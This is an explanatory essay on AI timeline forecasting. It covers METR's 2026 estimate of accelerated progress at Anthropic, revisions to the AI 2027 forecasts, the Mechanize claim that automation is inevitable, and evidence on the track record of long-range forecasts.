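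In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its old model had. The forecasters made this change mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate programming. Eleven months later, they moved their dates earlier again because of new evidence about this speedup.

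### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The new evidence came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

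The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

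METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. More computing power or a few good ideas from human researchers could also have raised the scores, and METR thought such factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

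Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, according to Anthropic, it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR therefore had little financial reason to exaggerate, and it had much better access than any outside forecaster. But its result is still an expert judgement about hidden data, which deserves less weight than a result readers could reproduce.

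### The forecast of November 2026

Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this number is to attribute 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. By this measure, events were five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

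Their own model had not predicted it. In forecasts published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. In August, the same version had given an even chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. This is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

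They extended the recent pace of progress, which gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. They also reran their main model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027.

The February date deserves the least confidence because the filter keeps only a small and unusual part of a model that had just made a large error, and the forecasters say they could not reach strong conclusions about why it was wrong. Several of the other methods rely on data from the same company, so their similar dates are weaker confirmation than they appear.

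The measurement may also be wrong. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, which would not surprise METR, the same calculation would give a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A forecaster who sees an uncertain measurement of something she thought very unlikely should revise her view somewhat, but also suspect the measurement.

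AI 2027 was right to revise its forecast when new evidence came in. But within a year and a half its dates moved years later and then earlier again, mostly because of one quantity that outsiders can barely observe. The dates depend so heavily on that quantity that they are as uncertain as it is, however detailed the rest of the model.

### Naam's evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

Other companies' internal records look much less dramatic. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours. Across tasks of all lengths, the success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

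The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work contradict the task-length trend. He estimated METR-style horizons for recent models from their ECI scores and compared them with horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times too high for both companies. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

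Naam lists three replies from critics: ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The objection to ECI is strong. METR later measured a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success. If the 50% and 80% horizons still differ by a factor of 5.5, as they did for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours instead of 26.7. The gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes would then shrink from 133-fold to about 36-fold, which is still very large.

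Impossible tasks could explain part of what remains. Suppose an agent has GPT-5's success curve, but 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, perhaps because it lacks access to some system. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls by more than four-fifths, while its 50% horizon falls by only about a third. A low 80% horizon may therefore reflect the tasks in a company's queue more than the agent's ability. Real jobs do include impossible tasks, though, and an employer cares how often the work gets done.

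Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the company is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, because it has not published comparable data. Naam criticises it for this, and the redactions in METR's assessment make the criticism hard to dismiss.

Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This may be his most important finding, because slower growth delays a forecast by more and more time. If horizons were shorter than forecast but grew at the forecast rate, the delay would be fixed. At one doubling every 3.6 months, for example, agents would close a 36-fold gap in about a year and a half.

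But OpenAI's data near the 50% level point to faster growth. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If k is the same as GPT-5's, the horizon grew about 3.6-fold in those seven months, or doubled every 3.8 months, almost the same pace as METR's. This assumes that the tasks were equally difficult in both months, but staff may have begun to give the agents different work. Still, Naam's case that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work is much stronger than the case that its progress there is slow.

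### From longer tasks to faster research

To predict a transformed society from METR's trend, a forecaster has to assume that success on test tasks carries over to real work, that better performance at real work speeds up AI research, and that faster research leads to still faster research. The forecaster also has to assume that the resulting systems can do most other jobs and will be allowed to do them.

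Success on benchmarks carries over only partly to real work. Separately from OpenAI's data, METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest ECI scores.

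The evidence that AI now speeds up programmers is better, though it is hard to say by how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI slowed experienced developers down in a randomised trial in early 2025, but that newer models now make them faster. METR no longer trusts the trial method, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

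Writing code is also only part of research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from more computing power and better software. If software contributes a fraction s of normal progress and computing power grows as before, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 3 times if s is a half, and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, making software improve 3 times as fast requires 3² = 9 times as much labour.

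Cotra estimates the speed-up of labour at perhaps 10 times, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. This agreement is not strong evidence, because Cotra's figure depends on how important experiments are assumed to be, and self-reports can be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

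### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. As in the growth models that led to a singularity, this loop keeps accelerating only if the speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forecasters call it a software-only singularity if the loop keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. If the speed-up falls short, progress gradually returns to the pace that new chips and new staff can sustain.

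Cotra argues that just extending the present acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. This may not happen, because by her own reasoning, the faster researchers find the easy improvements, the sooner those improvements run out. AI then has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Experiments also take time and computing power, which faster thinking doesn't supply. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. A year of faster progress at one company is some evidence that the loop has started, but very little evidence of how far it will go.

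The judgement tests matter here too, because an agent that runs experiments quickly but cannot tell which are worth running will make human researchers more productive without replacing them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. This is a much weaker claim than saying that AI can do research alone.

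### From AI research to everything else

AI that could do all AI research would not necessarily be able to do all other work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other abilities might not have sped up as much. AI research has the same advantage, because developers can often measure whether a new model is better. Teachers, managers and diplomats get slower and less certain feedback. Those who expect rapid change reply that automated researchers would find ways to train AI for such work. They might, but nobody has observed this, so the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35 to 65% chance that all white-collar work will be automated by the end of 2027 rests almost entirely on models and judgement.

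The effect on society would then depend on robots, construction, laws and the tasks that people keep for themselves, none of which METR measures. People may also act on the forecasts. In September 2026, while METR was examining his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies agreed to one, the forecast's condition would not be met, and the absence of a superhuman researcher at the end of 2027 would not show whether Lifland and colleagues had been right about the technology.

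## The claim that the course of AI is already fixed

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed civilisation's course "to a first approximation", so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. The founders therefore hold that a pause in AI development would only postpone full automation.

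Two years earlier, at Epoch AI, Besiroglu and Erdil had concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. The two positions are compatible because the essay says full automation will come but doesn't say when.

### The argument for inevitability

In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. People do not choose these dependencies, so they discover the "tech tree" and do not design it.
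2. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it.
3. Some inventions give their users a large and quick economic or military advantage that nothing else provides. Countries that refuse them fall behind, so attempts to prevent their development fail.
4. AI that fully replaces workers is such an invention. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

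Cohen's critics asked what would make a society adopt the arrangements that suit its technology. Barnett and colleagues can answer that competition will, an answer Cohen's version of Marxism lacked. Their two main kinds of evidence for the first two steps of the argument are simultaneous inventions and the parallel development of separate civilisations.

### Simultaneous inventions

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought it was normal for several people to make the same scientific discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once were the exceptions. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain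 in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues see something similar in AI. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

If Hall had never lived, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. The examples are good evidence that few inventors are indispensable, but weaker evidence that an invention must come soon after it becomes possible, because lists of simultaneous inventions leave out everything that people could have invented at the time but did not.

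The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave a rough idea of how much that might be. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Price imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The chance that k people reach for a given apple is about e^(−1)/k!, so about 184 apples attract two people and 61 attract three, which is close to Merton and Barber's figures, while about 368 attract nobody.

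If discovery works like this, people miss more than a third of the discoveries that are ready in the first round. The missed apples stay on the tree, and after a second round only about 135 remain. Simultaneous inventions therefore fit the claim that somebody will eventually make most possible inventions, but a forecaster cannot infer from them how many rounds a particular invention will take or how long each round lasts.

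### Separate civilisations

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been developing separately from Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, a monarch and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues infer from this that problems often have only one efficient solution.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. (His title compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved.) Historians often explain that the Aztecs had no animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people can push them. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again for well over a thousand years.

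These examples count against a fixed order of invention. People in Europe and Asia were using carts by about 3500 BC, five thousand years before Cortés. The Incas ran a large empire without writing, which earlier states in Mesopotamia and Egypt had used almost from the start. Barnett and colleagues can reply that they said "roughly", and that the Americas might have caught up in time. Nobody knows whether they would have, because the Spanish conquest intervened. Even if the reply is right, a theory that allows a delay of five thousand years can't help someone decide whether to expect an advance in AI in 2030 or 2060.

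### Technologies that people restrained

The third step of the argument, that bans on very useful technologies fail, is the easiest to test on recent history. Nuclear power looks like a counterexample, because its share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the mid-1990s. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, though neighbouring France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues say that restraint was easy because coal, gas and other sources do the same job at a similar cost. The same explanation works for supersonic airliners. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and passengers could still cross the Atlantic on slower, cheaper jets.

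Human cloning is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby, and dozens of countries forbid the attempt. They respond that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible. That is reasonable, but it means cloning is weak evidence for or against the claim that the course of AI is fixed.

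On the other side, they list restraints that failed. Smugglers took the designs of British industrial machinery abroad despite an export ban. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the claim that the course of AI is already fixed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, so no one could have kept the invention to one country for long. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could build them. South Africa built several and dismantled them. No country has used one in war since 1945. Competition ensured that several countries would have the bomb, but it did not determine how many,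 or what they would do with it.

Drago calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable because its defenders can claim that any technology people held back must not have offered a decisive advantage. This is slightly unfair, since the Mechanize essay gives a criterion that one could apply beforehand: the advantage must be quick and large, and there must be no good substitute. But the essay doesn't specify how large the advantage must be or how long a ban must last to count as a success. Unless its defenders set these thresholds, they can explain away almost any case, as Cohen could have done with an open-ended list of abnormal circumstances.

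### Whether, when and how

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that scholars who study one invention closely tend to find people making choices, while those who study whole centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. He thinks both can be right about what they study.

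Dafoe attributes the long trends to military and economic competition. His main example is Japan, whose rulers in the seventeenth century gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. (Historians disagree about how completely Japan gave up guns.) The policy lasted about two centuries. As an island, Japan could hold out longer than a country with powerful neighbours on its borders. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and modern cannon, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised.

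The story shows why one should separate three claims that determinists often conflate: that somebody will invent a technology, that somebody will invent it soon, and that people will use it in a particular way.

It is plausible that somebody will eventually invent AI that can do every job, if such AI is physically possible and research continues for long enough. But research could be interrupted. Some of the essay's critics point to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and a nuclear war had followed, there might be no AI industry today.

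Claiming that a development will come soon requires other evidence. Dafoe argues that some breakthroughs are likely to happen within a particular period. The basic methods for training neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. If they hadn't, somebody would probably have found them once any doctoral student could afford to experiment. This is a good reason to watch the price of computation, as Cotra did. But the price gives a date only if we know how much computation the breakthrough needs, which Cotra could not pin down.

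People can also make a technology arrive earlier or later within its window. Dafoe suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, may have arrived a couple of years early because of researchers worried about AI safety. Drago gives the larger examples of solar power, which governments subsidised before it could compete, and the moon landings, which the American government carried out long before any market would have. Solar power kept growing once it was cheap, but the moon landings stopped in 1972. This suggests that governments can bring a technology forward, but that it needs some advantage of its own to last.

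The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which assumes that people can change when automation arrives. Marx likewise called revolution a law of history and wrote a pamphlet calling for one. In the preface to *Capital*, he wrote that a society can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs" of its next stage. Drago sees a contradiction in both cases, but people can consistently try to hasten something they believe is inevitable. However, if one company can hasten automation, others can delay it, so the essay's argument cannot support an unconditional date.

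The claim about use is the weakest of the three. Refrigerators can run on gas as well as electricity, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the electric motors in household refrigerators to the electricity industry's influence over buyers decades ago. Robots may well clean rooms more cheaply than people, but cost does not settle who should sit on a jury, and people still watch human chess players even though a phone could beat them. Another of the essay's critics accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that who owns the machines and who gains from them are not fixed.

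Even so, Dafoe doubts that steering technology is easy. Anyone who wants to change the order of inventions has to find two routes that would both work, choose one that others aren't already taking, and predict the consequences of each. His example of a clear opportunity is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car. Drago similarly wants developers to build AI that makes workers more productive before others build AI that replaces them. He may be right that there is a market for it, but he concedes that he can't guarantee it will work.

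### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Merton also described how a false forecast can come true because people act on it, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a 1948 essay he imagined a healthy bank in 1932 that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. In 1936 he had described the opposite effect with an example from Marx. Socialists' warnings that workers would grow ever more miserable encouraged workers to form unions, which slowed or prevented the misery.

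In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Fear of that outcome helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the number stayed in single figures partly because people took the warning seriously.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, applies the idea to technology executives. She argues that an executive who says his product will be the most important in history is selling it, and that people who believe him will buy it, which helps make the prediction come true. She calls uncritical belief a form of "obeying in advance". The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast episode with Véliz, gives the example of an executive who says that AI will be doing your job next year. If enough managers believe this, they will reorganise their companies around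 AI. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is also suspicious of warnings of disaster, which he thinks let the people building AI present themselves as its indispensable guardians.

How far an executive's prediction can be self-fulfilling depends on what it is about. A bank's survival depends directly on what its depositors believe, and whether an office adopts AI depends largely on what its managers believe, but whether the AI can do the work depends on much more than belief. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Many investors believed in the company, but it had none in 2020. A warning that AI may kill everyone also fits the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy poorly, because people who believe it have a strong reason to prevent that outcome.

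Véliz is right to advise asking who gains from a prediction, and this is a good reason to give less weight to the dates executives predict. But a person with something to sell may still be right, so finding a motive does not replace checking the evidence. Her argument matters more for the inputs to a forecast, such as computing power. Companies buy chips and build data centres because they expect AI to become far more capable, and that spending helps make it more capable, much as chip makers kept to Moore's law by planning around it. A forecaster who extends the growth of computing power is therefore also assuming that investors will keep expecting AI to improve.

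### Chip export controls as a stated condition

Forecasters who assume no slowdown should state that assumption and give a second date for the case where it fails. Export controls are a good example of a policy that could change a timeline, because they affect an input that forecasters measure. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly because officials expected AI to matter for military power. In 2025 it stopped sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then allowed them again within months.

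Suppose a Chinese developer needs 1,000 times more effective computation than it has now to reach some level of ability. The first row below uses the growth rates that Epoch AI measured for 2020 to 2025. The other rows keep algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year and change only the growth in computation.

| Condition | Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years needed |
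|---|---|---|---|
| Controls have no effect | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 2.9 |
| Controls double the time computation takes to double | 1.9-fold | 5.7-fold | 4.0 |
| Controls stop growth in computation | None | 3-fold | 6.3 |

Someone who published only the first row as "about three years" would also be forecasting American trade policy without saying so. The lower rows are too optimistic for the developer if researchers need more computation to find better algorithms, and too pessimistic if the developer can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Controls on China would matter much less for a timeline about the first developer anywhere in the world.

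The forecast may also affect the controls. Suppose a forecaster thinks the developer has an 80% chance of succeeding by the end of 2029 without tight controls and a 20% chance with them. Suppose also that her forecast alarms officials, so that the chance of tight controls equals whatever probability p she publishes. The true chance of success is then

0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

If she publishes 80%, the true chance falls to 32%. But if she publishes 50%, the true chance is also 50%, so she can allow for the reaction and still be right. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the public's reaction changes smoothly with the number published. Finding it requires knowing how officials will react, which AI forecasters seldom know. She doesn't need to know this if she publishes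 the 80% and the 20% with their conditions attached, because the officials' choice determines which figure applies but doesn't change either one.

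## Which features separated the forecasts that held from those that failed

Stating conditions does not guarantee that a forecast will hold, and some forecasters who stated none have been right. The table takes one forecast from each of the nine cases so far, as a rough check of which features went with success. Its fifth column gives the number of years forecast divided by the number of years of data behind the forecast. Moore extended about five years of data by ten, so his ratio is 2.

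| Forecast | Measurable quantity and date? | Mechanism tested independently? | Said what would end the trend? | Forecast span ÷ data span | Independent past cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx, 1867: workers overthrow capitalism | No | No | Partly | No date | One | Failed |
| Rowen, 1996: China Partly Free by 2015 | Yes | Yes, with mixed results | Partly | 1 | Six | Failed |
| UN, 1963: 6.13 billion people in 2000 | Yes | Yes | Partly | 1 to 3 | Dozens | Held |
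| Turchin, 2010: growing instability in the next decade | Date only | Partly | No | 0.04 | About twenty, some of them related | Held, loosely |
| Moore, 1965: 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 | Yes | Partly | Partly | 2 | One | Held |
| Von Foerster, 1960: infinite population in 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.03 | One | Failed |
| Cotra, 2020: transformative AI, median about 2050 | Date, with a loosely defined outcome | No | Partly | 4 | None | Open |
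| *AI 2027*, 2025: AI takes over AI research in 2027 | Mostly | Partly | Partly | 0.4 | None | Open |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2025: full automation is inevitable | No | Partly | No | No date | Many inventions, chosen as examples | Open |

Two of the ratios depend on which data one counts. The UN's changes if one includes the rough estimates of world population from before 1950. Cotra's uses the seven years of data behind her weakest input, algorithmic progress.

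### What went with success

Naming a measurable quantity and a date did not make forecasts more accurate. Four of the six forecasts with a known outcome named both, and two of those four failed. Naming both did make it possible to score a forecast. Nobody can dispute that the forecast of an infinite population failed, but Marx's defenders can still say that capitalism has room to grow.

The ratio of forecast length to data length was no better a guide, though in theory it should matter. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the variance of a forecast is equivalent to σ²τ(1 + τ/m), where τ is the number of years forecast and m the number of years of data. Future shocks contribute σ²τ, and uncertainty about the trend adds τ/m times as much. That addition is 3% for von Foerster, who had almost two thousand years of data, and 200% for Moore. But the formula assumes that the same trend runs through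 the data and the forecast. Von Foerster could learn little from ancient and medieval populations about how many children people would want once they were richer and had contraception, whereas Moore's five data points came from the industry whose next ten years he was forecasting.

Von Foerster also said that a fall in family size would end his trend, and it did. The forecast still failed, but anyone who watched family size could have seen it failing by the late 1970s. Moore made better use of this approach in 1975, when he worked out which source of growth was running out and lengthened his doubling time.

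Independent testing of the mechanism best distinguished the forecasts that held from those that failed. Demographers had watched death rates and then birth rates fall in dozens of countries, and Moore had checked that 65,000 components would fit on a chip without overheating it. Nobody had tested the mechanisms behind Marx's or von Foerster's forecasts in that way. A test also has to cover the step that the forecast depends on, which makes Rowen's forecast harder to classify. Researchers had tested the link between income and democracy many times, but their best-supported result was about how democracies survive, not how they arise.

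Some forecasters predicted two things about the same subject at about the same time, which makes comparing the predictions fairer. Rowen was right about China's income but wrong about its freedom. Farmer and Lafond's range for the cost of solar modules contained the actual price, but solar power supplies far less of the world's energy than their simple extrapolation implied. Kim and Staetsky's fertility forecast for South Korea failed, but their count of girls who will be in their early thirties in 2045 is among the safest kinds of forecast. In each pair, the better forecast depended less on what people would choose to do. There are exceptions, such as processor clock speeds, which stopped growing even though their growth depended mainly on physics.

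All this is weak evidence. Many of these cases are famous because they were strikingly right or wrong, and anyone who writes "partly" in a cell already knows the outcome. With only six outcomes, some feature could also easily match most of them by chance. If someone filled in five feature columns by tossing a coin for each cell, each column would have a 7 in 64 chance of matching at least five of the six outcomes, and the chance that at least one column did so would be 44%.

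### Tetlock's experts

Studies that fix their questions before anyone knows the answers avoid part of this problem. Philip Tetlock ran the best known of them, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s to 2003, he collected about 82,000 probabilities from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. One question was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The possible answers covered every outcome without overlapping, so Tetlock could calculate how a random guesser would have scored.

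The experts Tetlock studied did little better in their own fields than outside them, and they had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed past rates of change would continue. He found that experts who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many, and that the first group did especially badly on longer-range questions in their own fields. This weakens the case for forecasting from a theory of history, although it does not prove that relying on one big idea caused the errors.

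Tetlock's study has almost no evidence on forecasts more than five years ahead, though people often cite it as proof that nobody can make them. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that most of the forecasts Tetlock called long-term looked three to five years ahead, and only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. Accuracy declined with distance, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from others' descriptions of the result. Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, provides even less evidence about forecasts decades ahead, because most of its questions closed within six months.

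### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people about events up to 25 years away, and the last of these forecast periods ended in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Participants counted as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject, which gave 4 experts on nuclear proliferation in 1988, 11 in 1997, and 9 experts on borders.

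The table shows average Brier scores over the three periods (lower is better). For comparison, it includes the score of a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of change as the probability, though nobody could have known that frequency beforehand.

| Forecasters | Average score | Score from the overall frequency | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
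| Others, on proliferation | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Border experts | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Others, on borders | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons a great deal but did not improve forecasts about borders at all. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders also grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the average score on borders was about 0.15, barely better than the 0.17 that forecasters would have got by always predicting the overall frequency.

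Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a nuclear bomb much better than what causes borders to change. They think one might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts by asking four questions: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether outside pressure or help could persuade it to stop. An expert who answers these questions is making a structural forecast. In 1997, one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

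This is the best evidence so far that people can forecast politics decades ahead, but there is very little of it. All the successes on proliferation come from those three countries. Tetlock deliberately chose slow-changing subjects on which forecasters had a chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and the scale offered nothing between 0 and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. If the experts were simply following the news about well-known weapons programmes, as sceptics can argue, their success is less impressive, though following such programmes is a sensible way to forecast.

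The study also shows that a good forecasting score on an unprecedented event can be misleading. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave an average chance of 11% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Had it happened within the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better). When a catastrophe doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability gets the best score, even if the true risk was high. Similarly, people who expected little from AI looked like good forecasters for decades, but this does not show that they understood it.

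### Why most old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from older forecasts instead of waiting decades to check new ones. He found a few studies that had scored large collections of forecasts and commissioned another, but judged that none supported firm conclusions.

Many old forecasts are too vague. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check. In 1980 a forecaster predicted that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but Muehlhauser's contractors found no figure for that year and had to estimate one. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and they had little reason to be careful if nobody planned to check their forecasts.

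A good hit rate means little without a baseline, such as a simple extension of the earlier trend, because the questions may have been easy. When one method beats another, the studies seldom show why. Open Philanthropy's review adds that results for one type of forecast may not apply to another.

These problems affect the nine cases too. None of the six forecasts with a known outcome came with a probability, so we can tell whether each was right but not whether its author was too confident.

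### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics had replied that people are bad at foreseeing such things, so he wanted a track record that nobody had selected for being good. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he commissioned the firm Arb Research to score predictions by the famous science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions about technology and marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous.

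The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases. The last column, calculated from Arb's counts, covers predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Share right: what technology could do | Share right: economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
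| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

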